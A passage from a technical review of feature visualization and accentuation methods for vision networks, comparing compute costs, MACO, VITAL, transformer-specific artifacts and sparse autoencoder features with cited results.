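multiply-adds. The first term is for processing each token separately, assuming the usual design in which the block's feed-forward layer is four times as wide as a token. The second is for comparing and mixing the tokens. ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer with 24 blocks, has 197 tokens of 1,024 numbers, which gives about 61 billion.

The table adds DINOv2-B, a mid-sized transformer trained without labels, and the giant version of the video model V-JEPA 2, applied to a still image. The last column assumes a graphics card that sustains 10 trillion multiply-adds per second.

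| Network | One forward pass | One accentuated image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 billion | 14 trillion | 1.4 seconds |
| DINOv2-B (12 blocks) | 23 billion | 84 trillion | 8 seconds |
| ViT-L/16 (24 blocks) | 61 billion | 220 trillion | 22 seconds |
| V-JEPA 2, giant (40 blocks) | 250 billion | 900 trillion | 90 seconds |

Generating a single picture is therefore practical even for a very large model. If 16 crops don't fit in GPU memory, one can process them in smaller groups and add up the gradients, which gives the same result.

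Longer runs and repeated attempts take much more computation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, synthesized pictures from noise through the giant V-JEPA 2 on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. They ran 3,000 steps per picture and made five pictures for each of seven brain regions. They describe computing power as the main bottleneck and put off optimizing videos and covering more brain regions because of it.

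### MACO fixes the strength of every wave

Feature visualizations of deep networks tend to fill with fine noise, even when the optimization adjusts weighted Fourier waves instead of pixels. In 2023, Fel and colleagues used a vision transformer to synthesize ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that fine waves were, on average, much stronger in these pictures than in ImageNet photographs. They did not see this with the older networks LeNet and VGG. They think that in very deep networks, fine patterns eventually come through despite the Fourier weights.

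Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), prevents fine waves from growing. The complex number that records one wave can be written as

z = r e^(iφ)

where r is the wave's strength, or magnitude, and φ is its position, or phase. MACO sets every r to the average for natural images and optimizes only φ, so a wave can shift but never get stronger. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize the phase because people recognize objects mainly from phase. The constraint also halves the number of values to optimize.

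They compared MACO with the weighted Fourier method on a ViT, on FlexiViT (a transformer that accepts patches of different sizes) and on the convolutional ResNetV2, using 500 class pictures for each network and method. MACO did better on all three of their measures for all three networks:

- **Plausibility** is the distance between a picture and photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. For the ViT it was 1,097 with MACO and 1,817 with the Fourier method (lower is better).
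- **FID** fell only slightly, from 258 to 242 for the ViT and from 318 to 313 for ResNetV2.
- **Transferability** is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class. Six other classifiers recognized between 48% and 84% of MACO's pictures for the ViT, against 25% to 62% of the Fourier pictures.

Fel and colleagues also gave 174 people the task with two partly covered copies of a photograph, this time for class logits. MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no pictures, or by about 2.0 when a transparency map hid the less important areas. The Fourier pictures did not help significantly. The ViT was the hardest network to predict, and the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for a ResNet50.

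In feature accentuation, MACO gave the slightly noisier, lower-contrast pictures mentioned earlier, even though Hamblin and colleagues used the seed image's own wave strengths for r. They think MACO is too restrictive here. A property of the Fourier transform supports this, because the sum of the squared wave strengths determines an image's total contrast, and the same holds for its fine patterns alone. Suppose the fine patterns in the iguana photograph have 8 units of squared contrast, 2 on the animal's scales and 6 in the grass. Making the scales 50% stronger raises their share to 2 × 1.5² = 4.5, which leaves only 3.5 for the grass. MACO therefore can't strengthen the scales without weakening fine detail elsewhere, which the distance penalty discourages.

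Hamblin and colleagues suggest that MACO suits deeper models, but they don't show accentuations for a deeper model. The evidence for their suggestion comes from images generated from noise. Starting from a photograph may reduce MACO's advantage, because a penalty in an early layer already discourages some fine noise.

### VITAL copies the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image so that its activations are distributed like those of about 50 reference photographs, instead of maximizing the response. The photographs either show the class or are the ones that activate the chosen unit most. For each channel, the method sorts the activations at all positions and pulls the largest towards the largest reference value, the second largest towards the second largest, and so on.

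Suppose a picture shows the same eye three times, and an eye-detecting channel has activations of 9, 0, 7 and 8 at four positions. If the sorted reference values are 6, 2, 1 and 0, the method pulls the 9 towards 6, the 8 towards 2 and the 7 towards 1. Two of the eyes should then fade, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would strengthen all three.

For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, which it calculates by distributing the unit's response backward through the network. This matters when a unit responds to ears and the images often show animals on grass, because the grass activates earlier channels but contributes little to the unit's response.

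Görgün and colleagues tested the method on five networks, including two large vision transformers. One of their measures was the share of pictures whose class CLIP named correctly. The table gives this share, with real photographs for comparison.

| Network | Photographs | VITAL | MACO | Weighted Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6% | 58.7% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
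| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 63.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 64.8% | 68.2% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L/32 | 65.8% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

MACO scored far lower in Görgün and colleagues' study than in Fel and colleagues' study. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and judges, and Görgün and colleagues had to choose MACO's settings, so the gap between MACO and VITAL may be smaller than it looks. VITAL also failed in some cases, such as ViT-L/32, where its pictures of a scorpion and a water snake didn't clearly show the animal.

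In a test using Fel and colleagues' covered-photograph task, 42 people answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL's pictures of hidden units, against 88.9% with MACO's. But the test covered only nine hidden units, all from a ResNet50, so it provides no evidence about transformers.

VITAL's main weakness as an explanation is that much of the content in its pictures comes from the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references for ResNet50, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, so its classifications did not show that the wrong photographs had influenced the pictures.

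VITAL also doesn't explain a chosen image, because it starts from a random one and its objective isn't tied to a particular photograph. Someone could start it from the iguana photograph with pictures of terrapins as references, but sorting discards the activations' positions, so the method wouldn't penalize moving a feature elsewhere in the image. The references would also pull the iguana towards a typical terrapin, even if the network hadn't responded to anything terrapin-like in the original.

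### Accentuation on vision transformers

The macaque experiments in Wang (2025) appear to be the only published use of accentuation on vision transformers. The results are most encouraging for adversarially trained transformers, but people usually want to explain ordinary ones. Wang's abstract doesn't give the regularization layer or λ, so other researchers can't copy these settings from it. No image-seeded results on larger transformers seem to have been published since.

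Pictures made from noise give some idea of what to expect from feature accentuation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applies the same Fourier method to three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 86 million parameters. The pictures for the ladybug logit had red and black spots in all four networks, but the transformer's pictures were generally more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries.

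Bladon and Bent got recognizable structure from a much larger transformer by allowing only coarse waves. They optimized the waves of a 64 × 64 image and enlarged the result to 256 × 256. They maximized the response of a brain region, as predicted by a model that takes the transformer's activations as input. For the FFA, the face region, the pictures contained eyes, noses and jaws. The best one had a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. Allowing color added a fine, adversarial-looking pattern over the face. An accentuation could also change only the coarse waves of a photograph, but then it couldn't exaggerate fine detail such as scales or fur.

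The penalty layer and λ that worked for InceptionV1 need rethinking for a transformer. The quarter-depth rule would put the penalty after block 6 of the 24 in ViT-L/16. That block outputs 196 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers, or 200,704 activations, the same number as mixed3a. But a unit in mixed3a responds to a small part of the image, while a token can draw on the whole image from the first block onward. A penalty at block 6 may therefore do less to keep changes local, and an earlier block may work better. Testing this would require comparing images made with the penalty at different layers, choosing λ again for each layer.

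The patch grid is another source of artifacts. ViT-L/16 processes each 16 × 16 square of pixels with the same weights, so its gradient can contain a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. Random crops should help, as they do with the checkerboards of convolutional networks, because a patch covers only 8 × 8 pixels of the picture when the crop is half the picture's width. But small crops would make a single token harder to explain, as they did for single units in InceptionV1, so single tokens probably need a similar minimum crop size.

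Masking also becomes harder for some features. Each patch token corresponds to a place in the image, so a feature's activations across the patch tokens can serve as the heatmap. Many transformers classify with a class token, which collects information from the whole image and doesn't correspond to any one place. Its features need an attribution method that traces them back to the patches.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

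Single units in vision transformers often respond to several unrelated things, so much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses sparse autoencoders to find features. Gu and colleagues note that researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the photographs or patches that activate it most. None of the studies below uses accentuation.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) uses patches from other photographs to explain a transformer's classification of a blue jay. The autoencoder finds similar patches, not all of them from blue jays, which suggests a feature for blue feathers. To test whether the prediction depends on this feature, the researchers suppress it, and the prediction changes to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. A later version, *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025), comes with code for any vision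 transformer and web pages where readers can make such edits themselves.

Other studies do synthesize pictures, but in different ways:

- *SALVE* (2025) uses the two older tools side by side for features in a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16. It synthesizes a picture of each feature from noise and uses heatmaps to locate the feature in particular photographs.
- *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* also starts from noise. It compares pictures of autoencoder features with pictures of single channels from the same layer of an image generator.
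- *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) explains individual ImageNet photographs in CLIP ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 blocks, by turning its internal representations into pictures with a diffusion model. With an existing method of this kind, many parts of the network produced similar pictures that did not resemble the photograph.

Gu and colleagues come closest to accentuation when they explain a feature of the class token. Their decoder takes only patch tokens as input, so they first score each patch feature by its influence on the class-token feature. They multiply the class-token feature's sensitivity to the patch feature by the patch feature's activation, then add up the absolute values over the most influential patches, so a patch feature that is absent from the photograph scores zero. They then change the patches along the directions of the highest-scoring features and decode the result.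 They also tried following the plain gradient, as accentuation does, but changed the patch tokens instead of the image. The selected features gave more stable visual changes and more consistent responses than the plain gradient.

Nobody appears to have published accentuations of autoencoder features, although the method allows them. Prince and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the options they want to try for their models of neurons. In a common design, the strength of feature k is

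z_k = max(0, e_k · h + b_k)

where h is the token, e_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant. If the feature is absent from a patch, z_k is 0 and so is its gradient. Accentuating z_k would then leave an iguana without bus features unchanged, unless a random crop happened to switch the bus feature on. This would remove much of the school-bus problem without a mask. Amplifying the feature's direction by taking its dot product with h, as in the usual definition of a feature, would not have this advantage.

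The number of features is a practical obstacle. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2-B. Accentuating ten photographs for each would take about a month on the card assumed above. Explaining one photograph takes much less time, since only about eight features are active per token. With 261 tokens, that is at most about 2,100 features, or about five hours of computing, and one could start with the features that contribute most to the prediction.

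Some of these features would also be hard to show with accentuation. Fel, Wang and colleagues found that classification relies on "Elsewhere" features, which respond everywhere except on the object. If the object is a rabbit, a mask made from such a feature's activations would show the background and hide the rabbit, although the rabbit's position determines the response. Amplifying the feature might even paint background over the rabbit. Other features represent properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur, and appear only in DINOv2's register tokens, which don't correspond to any location in the image.

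They also suggest that a concept in DINOv2 may correspond to a bounded region of activations near a typical example, rather than a direction that extends indefinitely. If so, moving further along a direction could take an image out of the region, and the strongest accentuation would not be the best picture of the concept. A graded series of images with moderate increases, like the ones Prince and colleagues made for neurons, would then be safer than a single image accentuated as strongly as possible.
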